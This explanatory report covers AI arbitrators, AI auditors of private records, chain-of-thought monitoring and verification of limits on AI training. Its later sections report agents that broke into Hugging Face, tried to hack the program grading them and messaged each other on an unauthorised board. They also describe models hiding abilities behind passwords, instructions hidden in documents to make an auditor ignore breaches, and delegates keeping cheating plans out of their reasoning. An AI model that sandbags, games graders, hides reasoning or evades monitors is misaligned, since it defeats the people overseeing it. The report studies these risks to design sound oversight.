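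Forethought thinks LLMs can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but not with the judgement or provable neutrality that high-stakes cases require. It suggests a pilot in which an AI also decides real arbitrations, but only the human arbitrator's decision counts. This would supply much of the missing evidence on the AI Arbitrator without putting anyone's money at risk. It would not show how well the system works once parties have a reason to manipulate it, for example by hiding instructions to the AI in a document.

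### Would a court enforce the award?

If the money isn't already in escrow, the winning party may need a court to make the loser pay. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that this could favour enforcing an AI's decision if both parties had agreed to one, but that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award. Courts have not settled this. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

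The act lets courts overturn an award for only a few reasons, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. Courts generally can't review the reasoning behind an award, and the law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn one. The winner can therefore rely on the award, but a party who loses because of an AI's mistake may have no remedy, so an appeal within the arbitration system is more important than it would be in a court case.

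In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between the care association ARIHQ and the public health body Santé Québec. The sole arbitrator had used an AI tool, and every legal source in the award was invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. According to Gowling WLG, the court refused to annul the award for an error of law, but annulled it because the arbitrator had failed to respect the procedure. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), an award may stand if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or secondary.

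The ruling leaves room for disagreement about whether parties can openly choose an AI arbitrator. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* says the court had to decide whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. On that view, an AI decision could be valid if the parties had chosen it. But Mayer Brown read the judgment as allowing AI to assist a decision but not to drive it, which would probably rule out an award made without a human arbitrator, even if both sides wanted it.

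California may ban uses of AI in arbitration that fall well short of full automation. Senate Bill 574, as the Daily Journal quotes it, would bar arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee adds that arbitrators would be responsible for every aspect of an award, however they used AI. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an early version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the AI Arbitrator, even though a human signs its awards. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* later described the bill, which still included the ban on delegation, as near enactment. Horton thinks that federal arbitration law could override a categorical state ban.

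Most countries enforce each other's arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, which refers to awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a country refuse to enforce one that violates its public policy. According to Mondaq, a losing party could use either provision to challenge an AI-drafted award, and a human signature reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The European Union's AI Act also classes some AI systems for dispute resolution as high-risk, which brings requirements for accuracy, transparency and human oversight.

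Parties who want an AI system to decide without any human involved could avoid calling its decision an "award". Their contract could instead make a payment due whenever a named AI system finds a breach, much as some contracts let an accountant fix the price of a company. If the money were already in escrow, the winner would not need a court's help, and the loser would have to sue to get it back. A court might still refuse to uphold the arrangement if one side had not understood it or the AI's finding was plainly absurd. But few people would pay to sue over $2,000, so in practice the AI's decision in a dispute of that size would usually be final, even if it was wrong.

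## What makes an agreement monitorable?

An agreement is monitorable when the parties can detect breaches reliably enough to deter them, at a cost and a loss of privacy they accept. An arbitrator can rule only on the evidence it receives, so in a dispute over a shared aquifer, someone first has to find out how much water each farm pumped.

### Breaches that a neighbour can see but not prove

Some breaches, like the neighbour's pump heard running all night, are observable but not verifiable. Economists use this distinction to explain why real contracts leave so much out. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore in the 1980s, parties gain little from a term that no court could verify.

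An observable breach can still have consequences, because the farm that kept its word can stop restraining itself next season. But that threat won't deter a farmer who is about to sell his farm, and the other farm can take his deposit only if it can prove the breach.

Grossman and Hart considered another remedy, changing who owns an asset, because the owner controls it in every case the contract doesn't cover. If one company owned both wells and the farmers shared its profits, neither would gain by overdrawing. But each farmer would have less reason to look after a well that was no longer theirs.

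Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that two parties who both know the truth can, in theory, often get each other to reveal it using a system of reports, challenges and fines. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that slight doubts about what the other side knows can make such systems fail. AI could help more directly, by finding evidence in records that are too long for a person to read or too sensitive to hand over.

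### How accurate a monitor has to be

Suppose overdrawing gains a farm 1 unit a season. A monitor flags a farm that overdraws with probability *p*, and wrongly flags an honest farm with probability *q*. Every flagged farm pays a penalty *F*. A farm that overdraws gains 1 and pays *pF* on average, while a farm that restrains pays *qF* on average. Restraint is therefore better under the same kind of condition as with a fallible arbitrator:

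(*p* − *q*) × *F* > 1

With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and a penalty of 2, the left side is 1.6, so both farms show restraint. If *p* falls to 0.6 and *q* rises to 0.2, the left side is 0.8, and both farms overdraw unless the penalty is raised above 2.5.

The table shows what a larger penalty would cost honest farms, if the fines go to an outside fund.

| *p* | *q* | Penalty must exceed | Honest farm's average loss at that penalty |
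|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |

An honest farm earns 3 when both restrain and 1 when both overdraw. In the last row, mistaken fines would cost it 2 a season, so it would gain nothing by signing. If the fines went to the other farm, they would cancel out on average between two honest farms, but either could still lose 10 in a bad year.

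Occasional inspections can deter as well as constant ones. If the monitor checks a farm only one season in four, *p* and *q* both fall to a quarter of their former values. A penalty four times as large then restores the incentive, and an honest farm still loses the same amount on average. The obstacle is that the farms would have to deposit four times as much cash.

### Why most alarms can be false

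Suppose a water district monitors 1,000 farms, 10 of which take more water than agreed. If the monitor flags a violator with probability *p* = 0.9 and an honest farm with probability *q* = 0.1, it will flag about 9 of the 10 violators and 99 of the 990 honest farms, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, it will flag about 6 violators and 198 honest farms.

The monitor still deters cheating, because the condition for deterrence doesn't depend on how many farms cheat. But a district that treats every flagged farm as a cheat will mostly punish honest people. As deterrence succeeds and fewer farms cheat, a larger share of the flagged farms are honest. If only one farm in the district overdraws, the accurate monitor produces about 100 false alarms for every true one.

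The district should therefore check flagged farms again before penalizing them. Suppose a second check of the 108 flagged farms is as accurate as the monitor, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. About 8 cheats and 10 honest farms would fail both. If only those farms pay the penalty, *p* falls to 0.81 and *q* to 0.01. Their difference is still 0.8, so the same penalty still deters cheating, but an honest farm's average loss falls by 90%. For its errors to be independent, the second check has to use different evidence, such as evidence from a visit to the well.

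### How an AI auditor works

A meter can show how much water went through one pump. To find out whether Farm B also used an old well behind the barn, someone might have to compare its electricity bills, crop sales and repair invoices. B would rather not show these to a competitor. An AI auditor could read them and tell Farm A only whether B kept to the limit:

1. The farms agree on the auditor, the questions and the form of the answers. One question might be whether B pumped more than 100 units between April and September.
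2. B gives the auditor access to its records.
3. The auditor compares the records with each other and asks for anything missing, such as the electricity bill for July.
4. The auditor sends both farms a short report. It answers the questions and states how complete the records were and whether anything in them looked like an attempt to mislead.
5. The auditor deletes its copies of B's records.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype in which an LLM auditor inspects private code. Before the audit, the owner computes a hash of every file so the auditor can detect any later change. The other party's AI agent then asks questions, and the auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer comes with a signed certificate. The auditor's full reasoning goes into an encrypted file that only the owner can open, for example to defend itself in court.

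Rowstron tried the system on the code for 21 published computer-science papers. When given the right paper, the agent usually concluded that the code implemented the paper and had produced its results. Five answers were unexpected but seemed correct when a person inspected them. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper, the agent answered no every time. Each audit with the right paper took 20 to 85 minutes.

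Spotting a random wrong paper is an easy test, because a cheating party will submit something that looks right. In a harder example from Rowstron, an early draft of his own paper described limits on the number of questions before he had built them, and the auditor found that they were missing from the code. But he has not checked every answer by hand. The prototype also only imitated a trusted execution environment, and it sent material from the private files to an outside company's model.

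### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the problem of sharing information for a limited purpose into five parts. For the audit of Farm B, they would be:

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody else can read B's records while the auditor processes them |
| Output privacy | Farm A can't work out B's crop prices from the answers |
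| Input verification | The records are genuine |
| Output verification | The agreed auditor produced the answers from those records |
| Flow governance | Neither farm can change the questions or the auditor alone |

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) warns that privacy and verification can conflict. If only the auditor sees B's invoices, nobody else can notice that one is forged.

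The same approach could help citizens check public institutions. In Britain, hundreds of people who ran post offices were wrongly prosecuted because the Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed false shortfalls. An AI system with continuous access to internal fault reports could have compared them with the Post Office's public statements about Horizon and alerted an oversight body to any discrepancies without publishing the reports.

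Public oversight differs from a private audit because the institution may not want it. Farm B accepts an auditor to get a deal, but a ministry may hand over its files only if the law requires it. The scale is also larger. If a system examines 100,000 decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the proper ones, officials will have to answer about 1,000 false accusations. The safest approach would be to start with oversight bodies that already have legal access to the files, and to have a person review serious alarms before anyone publishes them. Researchers could first test such systems on internal documents made public after old scandals, such as Enron's emails.

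### How well LLMs detect breaches

Few tests report both *p* and *q*, and a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured both by asking LLMs to check the accounts of 43 large US companies, which were consistent, and 62 altered versions, each with one wrong number inserted.

| System | Errors found | Clean accounts flagged | Penalty needed on the aquifer |
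|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | More than 1 |
| Fixed set of arithmetic checks | 51.6% | 0% | More than 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | More than 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | More than 21 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% | No penalty is enough |

The last column shows the penalty that would deter overdrawing if a monitor with the same error rates watched the farms. The seven models in the bottom row flagged every set of accounts, so a farm would pay the same penalty whether it cheated or not.

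The models' arithmetic was mostly right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the accounts gave current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference came from items that the simplified accounts didn't list. Panda's instructions included a checklist of sums, which may have encouraged this mistake, and he warns that the results apply only to that set of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstated its ability, because some inserted numbers had tell-tale decimals. When Panda rounded them, the model found 79 per cent of the errors, still without a false alarm. The test included only 43 clean accounts, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

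An older test had the opposite result. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs rarely flagged correct accounts, but GPT-4 identified the type of error only about half the time. Error rates evidently depend heavily on the task and the instructions. Parties should therefore measure an AI auditor's error rates on records like their own before they set a penalty.

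Newer models can do well when the rules are explicit. *CXBench* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether an AI customer-service agent had followed the required process in 120 cases. Of the 93 cases that a human expert failed, the model caught 83, or 89 per cent. It wrongly failed 4 of the 27 that the expert passed, or 15 per cent. At those rates, a penalty above about 1.3 would deter the farms from cheating. But the researchers had used the same cases to refine the model's instructions, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

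Legal rules take more judgement to monitor. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), LLMs rated how well 120 written excerpts complied with the European Union's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert rating on all but seven excerpts. However, some models gave higher ratings than the experts, and an auditor that does this will miss more breaches.

The results are much worse when someone has written the records to deceive. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 294 misleading passages from company reports in cases where US regulators had taken action. For example, a company might attribute its growth to customer demand when it had booked sales too early. GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1 per cent of the passages as misleading, and the best model recognised 24.5 per cent.

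But the models saw only the passages, and often nobody could have spotted the deception from the text alone. In another task, Liu and colleagues gave the models the original and corrected figures, and most models labelled every false explanation as misleading. That task had no honest explanations, so a model that labelled everything misleading would have scored just as well. An auditor that reads only what a party chooses to write will probably miss most skilled deception, and it is still unclear how well LLMs can tell honest accounts from dishonest ones when they have the figures.

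### Ways to cheat an accurate auditor

Even a perfect reader can reach a wrong answer if the records are false or incomplete. Hashes prevent Farm B from changing a file during the audit, but B could have forged the file the week before. The best defence is to compare B's records with sources that B doesn't control, such as the electricity company's bills or a satellite image of its fields. The farms could also install a sealed meter that signs each reading as it takes it. If an important record is missing, the auditor should be able to answer "unsure", and the contract should make B responsible for supplying the record so that B can't avoid penalties by losing it.

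Farm B could also overdraw from a well that appears in no record. An audit can show that a connected pump stayed within its limit, but it can't rule out other pumps. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype LLM auditor that runs in real secure hardware, and proposes that a human auditor with wide access return periodically to check that the automated audit still covers what it should and to look for activity outside it. For the farms, someone would walk the land once or twice a season. This makes the audit more expensive, but without it B could answer the auditor truthfully about the connected pump while overdrawing from the unrecorded well.

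B might also hide instructions in an invoice telling the auditor to ignore any breach. Rowstron thinks no auditor that reads the files can fully prevent this. His system instead preserves evidence of the attempt, because the hashes tie B to the exact files it supplied and B signs a record of the session. This deters B only if someone later finds the hidden text and can punish B for it. A public model makes the attack easier, since B can rehearse on its own copy until a trick works. A secret model would be harder to rehearse against, but A and B couldn't both inspect it. *Auditor in a box* suggests running a detector for such instructions and letting a party appeal if the detector is wrong.

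Vague terms make an auditor's answers less reliable even when nobody cheats. Rowstron's agent also judged whether each codebase seemed complete, was of production quality and used cryptography correctly. These answers shouldn't have depended on which paper the agent had, but 18 of the 63 changed when it got the wrong one. Questions that contain a number and a date are safer than questions about "reasonable" conduct, which the farms could leave to an arbitrator. The farms should also check that the auditor applies their rule rather than reacting to the general tone of the records. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tests this by deleting, swapping or reversing a rule to see whether the model's verdict changes.

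The auditor's answers can also reveal secrets. Each of Rowstron's four possible answers carries at most two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With a limit of 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a program or a 256-bit encryption key, but more than enough to reveal a price, such as the farmer's limit for her irrigation pump. Farm B should therefore approve the questions as well as their number. In *Auditor in a box*, both parties sign the full plan in advance, and the auditor might release a single bit each week.

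*Auditor in a box* also proposes an appeals process for false alarms. A flagged party gets time to submit more evidence or a better-worded question, which the auditor considers in private. A public log lists successful and failed appeals, so that a party can't quietly try one excuse after another. The proposal assumes that a wrongly flagged party can always find evidence to clear itself, which is too optimistic. If B's meter failed in July, there may be no record of how much B pumped.

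### Can people monitor deals between AI delegates?

Suppose each farm has an AI delegate that renegotiates the pumping limits every week. The owners now have to monitor both the pumps and what the delegates agree to. They could begin with a log in which every message carries a hash of the one before it, as in Rowstron's audits. If both delegates sign each entry, neither owner can later remove a message or claim that its wording was different. An LLM could read the log and report any promise that exceeded an owner's instructions.

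A log records only the messages sent through it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents weren't representing anyone in a negotiation, but the incident shows that agents meant to be isolated may still communicate.

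The owners also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. A digital signature can show that today's messages come from the holder of the same key as last week's, but not who controls the agent or whether that person also controls three other bidders. Attestation can confirm that an agent runs particular code, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that this helps only if the other party knows what that code does, and companies often keep their code secret. The survey describes a possible solution in which an LLM inspects the code inside secure hardware and publishes only a score.

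Side deals are harder to detect. The delegates of two well-drilling firms might agree to keep their quotes high without leaving any message about it. An auditor could compare their quotes with those from delegates that have had no contact, though similar prices can also come from similar costs. The firms' customers could make a side deal harder to carry out by requiring all payments and messages to go through monitored accounts, but delegates that meet every week could still trade favours without payments or messages. No published test seems to measure how often a monitor catches such deals or wrongly suspects honest delegates.

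### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If Farm B's delegate writes that it should accept the limit now and exceed it in August, a monitor could catch the plan before B pumps any water. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring such reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

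*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring. The model must need to write out its reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match how the model reached its decision. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

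These conditions became harder to meet in 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. It also said the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible and informative.

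Media reports attribute part of Astra's change to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

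OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The company has seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and found it less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. These findings are more reassuring for a developer that monitors its own model than for Farm A, because B writes its delegate's instructions and could tell it to keep any plan to cheat out of its reasoning.

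A model that needs to write out its reasoning can still leave out what influenced it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found this in models with up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The study covered only harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a model would conceal a plan to break an agreement.

B also won't want A to read the reasoning of B's delegate, because it may mention the worst terms B would accept. An AI auditor could read it on A's behalf, but only if the developer releases the full text. Developers have a reason to refuse, because competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of them.

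Most of the published figures come from the developers' own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies and check whether the reported detection and false-alarm rates are accurate. Even if they confirm good rates, those rates might not apply to a delegate whose owner wants it to cheat. For now, the farms would do better to base penalties on meter readings and payments, and to use a delegate's reasoning only to decide when to inspect the wells.

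## Could AI help verify limits on AI development?

Two AI developers that agree to slow down face the same temptation to cheat as the two farms on the aquifer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring AI developers is harder than monitoring a pump, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones for customers. If the developers are in different countries, no court can collect a penalty, and each government's intelligence agencies could help hide a breach.

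### What the parties have promised so far

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The letter doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so there is no commitment to verify. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected in August that "pacing" could mean many policies. It proposed setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing models.

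In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

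Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need an exemption from US antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and said it was at the very edge of what is possible. The comparison may be too hopeful, because the 1972 SALT agreement relied on satellites that could photograph missile silos, and satellites can't show how fast a company's models are improving.

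OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A rule about releases would be easy to verify because product launches are public, but it would not limit the models a company uses internally.

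In October, Anthropic let in its first embedded evaluators, six staff from METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit such a company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

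A separate METR study, published on 5 November, shows some of what such access can achieve. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. The study appeared less than two months after Amodei's call to slow down, but the acceleration was not a breach, because Anthropic had promised to give evaluators access, not to keep to a particular speed.

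The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, doesn't mention speed either. A company could comply with it fully and still train as fast as it liked. The accord asks each company for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method.

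In September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which sets any limits on AI. In November, the US treasury secretary said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Neither government could easily tell if the other withheld an incident.

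In November, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. By December, there were doubts about even the first step. According to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

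### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose two states did agree on a number, and capped any training run at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. The size of a run follows from four quantities:

Operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per chip in a year. A secret run that reached the cap in a year would therefore need about 80,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip would require roughly 1.4 kilowatts, and all of them together would draw about 110 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 American homes.

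A site like that is hard to hide. It needs a large grid connection or its own generators, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. But if the states set the cap at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a secret run would need only 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts of power, as much as many ordinary factories use. A stricter limit is therefore harder to verify. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the site needed for a secret run shrinks with each generation.

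Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes an even coarser rule, a US–China limit on the gigawatts of new data centres. Verifying it would be simple, mostly a matter of watching construction sites. But the rule would also limit data centres that only run existing models, and both sides could still train whatever they liked on the chips they already have.

### Checking chips, records and people

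*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes locating chips from showing that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. A register could help locate chips by tracking each new one from the factory, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory they need. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the registered chips.

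If a state has registered a million chips and diverted 80,000, a sample of 50 has a 98 per cent chance of including a missing one. But honest owners lose chips too. If 1 per cent have broken and been scrapped without paperwork, a sample of 50 would include a missing chip about 40 per cent of the time even if nobody cheated. A sample of 1,000 would distinguish the two cases clearly, because inspectors would expect about 10 missing chips from an honest state and about 90 from one that had also diverted 80,000. Sampling doesn't help with chips that companies sold before the register began.

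A chip could also report roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends it a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it to reply from another machine.

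To show what known chips are doing, a developer could keep a detailed record of each training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's numerical settings, or weights, along with the data and code that produced them.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each saved file, so it can't change the files later.
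3. The chips themselves occasionally save a piece of what is in their memory, which inspectors can compare with the record.
4. Inspectors pick some segments of the run at random, repeat the calculations and check that they lead from one saved set of weights to the next, within a small allowance for rounding.

If the developer faked 50 of 1,000 segments, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time and use 6 per cent as much computing as the original run.

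This proves that the declared run took place as described, but the developer might have trained something else on the same chips, so inspectors also need to account for the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips can run for a total of 72 million hours. If the records account for 60 million, the missing 12 million could supply about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At that rate, the developer would need nearly five years to reach the cap. Inspectors could accept a gap of this size at one site, but not at ten.

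Chips could also enforce a limit. In one design, a chip stops after a set number of operations unless it receives a new signed licence. In another, each chip can exchange data quickly with a few dozen neighbours but only slowly with any others, so it can run models but is poorly suited to large training runs. Both designs would require new chips, and a state would worry that its rival had built in a way to switch the chips off.

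Inspectors and whistleblowers can find violations that instruments miss. Inspectors could walk through a data centre, compare its cabling with the declared plan and interview staff. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers might help more. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. But a government would choose those 200 for their loyalty and threaten them with prison. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. And as AI takes over more of AI research, fewer people need to know about a secret run.

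### What AI would add

Most of these checks don't need AI. AI would mainly help where inspectors have too much material to read, or where the material's owner won't let a person read it.

| Check | Needs AI? | How far along |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | No, but AI can search more sites | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip registers and spot checks | No | Possible for new chips, weak for those already sold |
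| Location reports from chips | No | Nvidia demonstrated optional software in 2025 |
| Repeating parts of a training run | No | Researchers have tried it on small models |
| Chips that limit their own use | No | Mostly designs |
| Reading confidential logs and code | Yes, if no person may see them | Prototypes on other kinds of records |
| Testing a rival's model in a secure facility | Partly | No known trial between rival states |

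Whether the whole system is ready depends mostly on the hardware. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One is built into chips, two use devices attached to them and three rely on people. They concluded that states could eventually check compliance, but that some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested. The Institute for Progress wants a US consortium to create hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the technology isn't ready to rely on.

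AI could make the biggest difference by reading what the owner refuses to show anyone. Anthropic withheld details of its models' design from METR, a friendly organisation in its own country. American and Chinese developers would be very unlikely to show such details to inspectors from the other country. An AI auditor could read the code, the job schedules and the saved weights, and report only whether any run had exceeded the cap. It could also follow up on odd details, such as a job labelled "customer service" that ran for six weeks without handling any customer requests.

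But a frontier model is valuable enough that a rival state might physically attack the auditor's hardware, and existing designs don't reliably withstand such attacks. The two sides could instead put the auditor in a building that both guard, with no outside connection. They could choose its computers at random from a larger batch, so that neither side would know beforehand which ones to tamper with, and destroy them afterwards. They would still need to agree on whose AI model does the reading.

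Outside the data centre, AI could compare satellite images with customs records, orders for transformers and cooling equipment, and job advertisements. Inspectors could use the combined evidence to decide where to look, though no single item would prove much, since a new aluminium smelter also needs large transformers. Many leads would be false alarms, so states would need a simple second check, such as a closer satellite image, before demanding a visit.

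States might also agree on a rule about what a model can do, such as a ban on using it to run AI research until it passes certain safety tests. A developer doesn't want its rival to copy the model, and the rival doesn't want the developer to see the tests and train for them. In a jointly guarded facility, the developer could load its model and the rival could load its tests, and only an agreed score would leave the building. An AI examiner could adapt its questions to the model's answers, unlike a fixed list. Inspectors would later check that the model in the developer's data centres has the same hash as the one that was tested.

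The hash can't rule out a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers have trained models that hide an ability unless the user supplies a password, and a developer could do the same. A model might also interfere with the test without its developer intending it. Amodei notes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them. A good score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence than a count of chips.

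### Four ways around a cap

A state that wanted to exceed the cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations could build a secret site. It would have to obtain 80,000 chips without leaving a gap in the register, hide the power supply and keep the staff quiet. It might divide the chips among ten sites of 11 megawatts each, since developers can train a model across distant sites, though less efficiently. Each site would be much harder to see from above, but 80,000 chips would still be missing from the register, and inspectors could also look for the links between sites.

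The state could instead hide the run in a declared data centre by labelling it as work for customers. Inspectors could detect ordinary training because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data and the weights keep changing. A model that only serves customers has fixed weights, so inspectors could check for changes by comparing random samples of the chips' memory. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is harder to detect because it spends much of its computing on producing answers, as serving customers does, and updates the weights between batches. Inspectors would need to find the chips that calculate the updates, which might be a small part of the site.

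A simpler trick is to split the run. The state trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, declares it finished, and starts a "new" run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run is legal, but training the final model has taken 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total. The limit would have to apply to the combined total of all the runs that contributed to a model, and inspectors would compare the hash of the starting weights with the hashes of earlier models. A developer might also combine several models or train a new one on an old one's answers, so an AI auditor could help by working out from the code which earlier models contributed.

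Finally, the state could improve its methods while obeying the cap, which would give inspectors no grounds to object. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing needed for a given ability in language models about every eight months. At that pace, after two years a run at the cap would achieve what once took eight times as much computing. The states would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make a secret site smaller and easier to hide.

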